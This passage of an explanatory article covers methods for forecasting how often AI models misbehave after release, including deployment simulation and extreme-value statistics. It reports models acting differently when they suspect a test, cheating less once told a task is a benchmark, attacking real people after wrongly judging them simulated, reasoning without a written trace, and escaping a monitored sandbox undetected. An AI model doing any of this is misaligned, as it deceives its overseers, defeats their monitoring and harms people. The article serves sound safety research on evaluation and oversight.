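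Forecasts are more accurate when they use conversations similar to those the model will have after release. The average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on much older models. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, so outside researchers can make rough forecasts without OpenAI's private data.

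Simulated replies can also reveal misbehavior that nobody has defined yet. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the study's automated search would have found it before release. But this is a single example of a fairly common behavior, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search. For GPT-5.4, they found no new kinds of misbehavior in real conversations, but they could expect to detect only kinds that occurred in at least three of every 100,000 replies.

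### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because its commands change files and call outside services. The original repository or website may have changed, and letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used a language model to invent the response to each command. They tested it on about 120,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult:

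- the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where it could run commands that needed no outside access
- a database of past commands and responses
- read-only versions of network services

Another model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

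When GPT-5.4 repeated its own work in this environment, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs. Forecasting a new model's behavior is harder, because the original run helps the simulator most when the new run follows a similar path. A stronger agent may try things that no recorded run contains.

*How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among OpenAI's methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing. The company in the running example could use deployment simulation only if it had recordings of programmers asking an earlier agent to write tests. If it has used its agent only to fix bugs, it has no such requests to replay.

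### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Replaying conversations can measure the rate of a misbehavior only if it is common enough to appear in the replays. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would have about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while ten billion uses would include about 100 of them.

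If a million tests produce no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, ten billion uses would still produce about 30,000 failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring how close it came to a failure. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query with a p of one in 10,000 will almost always look safe when tested once, but it is riskier than a query with a p of one in a billion.

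The method turns each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ:

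Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose the tests show that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the formula, every further tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the riskiest query |
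|---|---|---|
| 100 (from tests) | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (from tests) | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 0.065 |

The tests would probably contain no failures, yet they predict that a million queries will include one that gets a harmful answer about 6.5% of the times it is asked.

The danger can be measured by the riskiest query or by the chance of at least one failure across all queries. If each query is used once, that chance is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces a failure and Π multiplies over all the queries. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure have a 63% chance of producing at least one, although none of them is risky by itself.

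Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than tenfold. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores follow a bell curve.

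Most of these experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but only approximates the chance that the model gives useful instructions.

### When deployment contains something new

The formula assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare but dangerous kind of query. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a coded language that gets past the model's safety training. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, while ten million uses would include about 100. If the test includes none, the line fitted to its scores reflects only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low.

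Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better formula can't always solve this problem. If a model's scores on common inputs contain little information about its scores on rare inputs, no formula can recover the rare scores from the common ones.

The forecast can also be wrong if the highest scores don't follow a straight line. It is too low if scores rise faster than the line as inputs get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly. Random variation in the test sample also usually makes the forecast slightly too high.

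The forecasts were often too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 language models on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all 11 models.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the existing formula works better. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part that represents the tests and a large part that represents deployment. They use the small part to forecast the highest risk scores in the large part, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error. A model could become predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous, so they allow only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

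This was tested in a game where a language model must never reveal a password, and in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without falling into rare traps. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new inputs.

| Training | Password game | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| To make failures predictable | about 60 | 14 |
| To reduce risk (password game) or raise the score (grid world) | less than 6 | about 14 |

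In the password game, the first kind of training lowered the worst risks about as much as ordinary safety training did, but changed the model's behavior on ordinary prompts over a hundred times less. In the grid world, it had no clear advantage until the researchers also used past errors to correct the forecasts afterwards. The forecast error then fell from its starting value by a factor of 52 with the first kind of training and 26 with ordinary safety training.

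The gains on real toxic prompts were smaller. A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the typical squared error for the small model Qwen3-0.6B by a factor of 3.3. In one case with an unusually large error, the forecast went from about 60 times too low before training to within a factor of two of the true value afterwards.

These models are small, and the tasks are mostly artificial. The training set must also be large enough to include the rare kinds of input, so the method offers no obvious protection against a kind that first appears after release. Accurate forecasts don't make a model safe, since a developer may correctly forecast a high risk.

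### Models that recognize tests

Every forecast from tests assumes that the model would behave the same way in real use. That assumption fails if the model can recognize tests and acts differently in them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

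A Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could distort a forecast. If a model suspects a test in a share s of cases, its overall rate of misbehavior is

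r = s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₂,

where r₁ is its rate when it suspects a test and r₂ its rate when it doesn't. Suppose r₁ is 0.1% and r₂ is 5%, and the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 5% of real ones. The tests would show a rate of 0.3%, while the rate in real use would be 4.8%, or 16 times higher. The extreme-value formula would fail too, because its scores would mostly describe how the model behaves under suspicion. In terms of the domain adaptation bound, a model that can tell tests from real use has found a large divergence between them, however similar they look to the developer.

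The values of r₁ and r₂ in this example are invented, and researchers have little evidence of the values for real models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

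Anthropic's audit found that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. To correct test results for this awareness, a forecaster needs to know how much it changed the model's behavior and whether it made the model look better or worse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of either.

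Safety tests can make an agent look either more or less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure changed its success rate, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed it in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction to every test.

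A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

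Deployment simulation reduces the problem of models recognizing tests because it uses real conversations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether recorded runs came from tests or from ordinary use. It labeled at least 98.9% of runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Models more suspicious than GPT-5.2 might notice differences it missed.

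Even in a perfectly realistic simulation, developers can miss misbehavior that leaves no written trace. Automated checks for deception often rely on the model's written reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

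Checks limited to a model's actions also miss a lot. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try.

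Undetected misbehavior also makes forecasts harder to verify. Williams and colleagues use the same automated checks before and after release, so any behavior the checks miss would be absent from both the forecast and the measured outcome. The two could then agree closely even if both were far too low.
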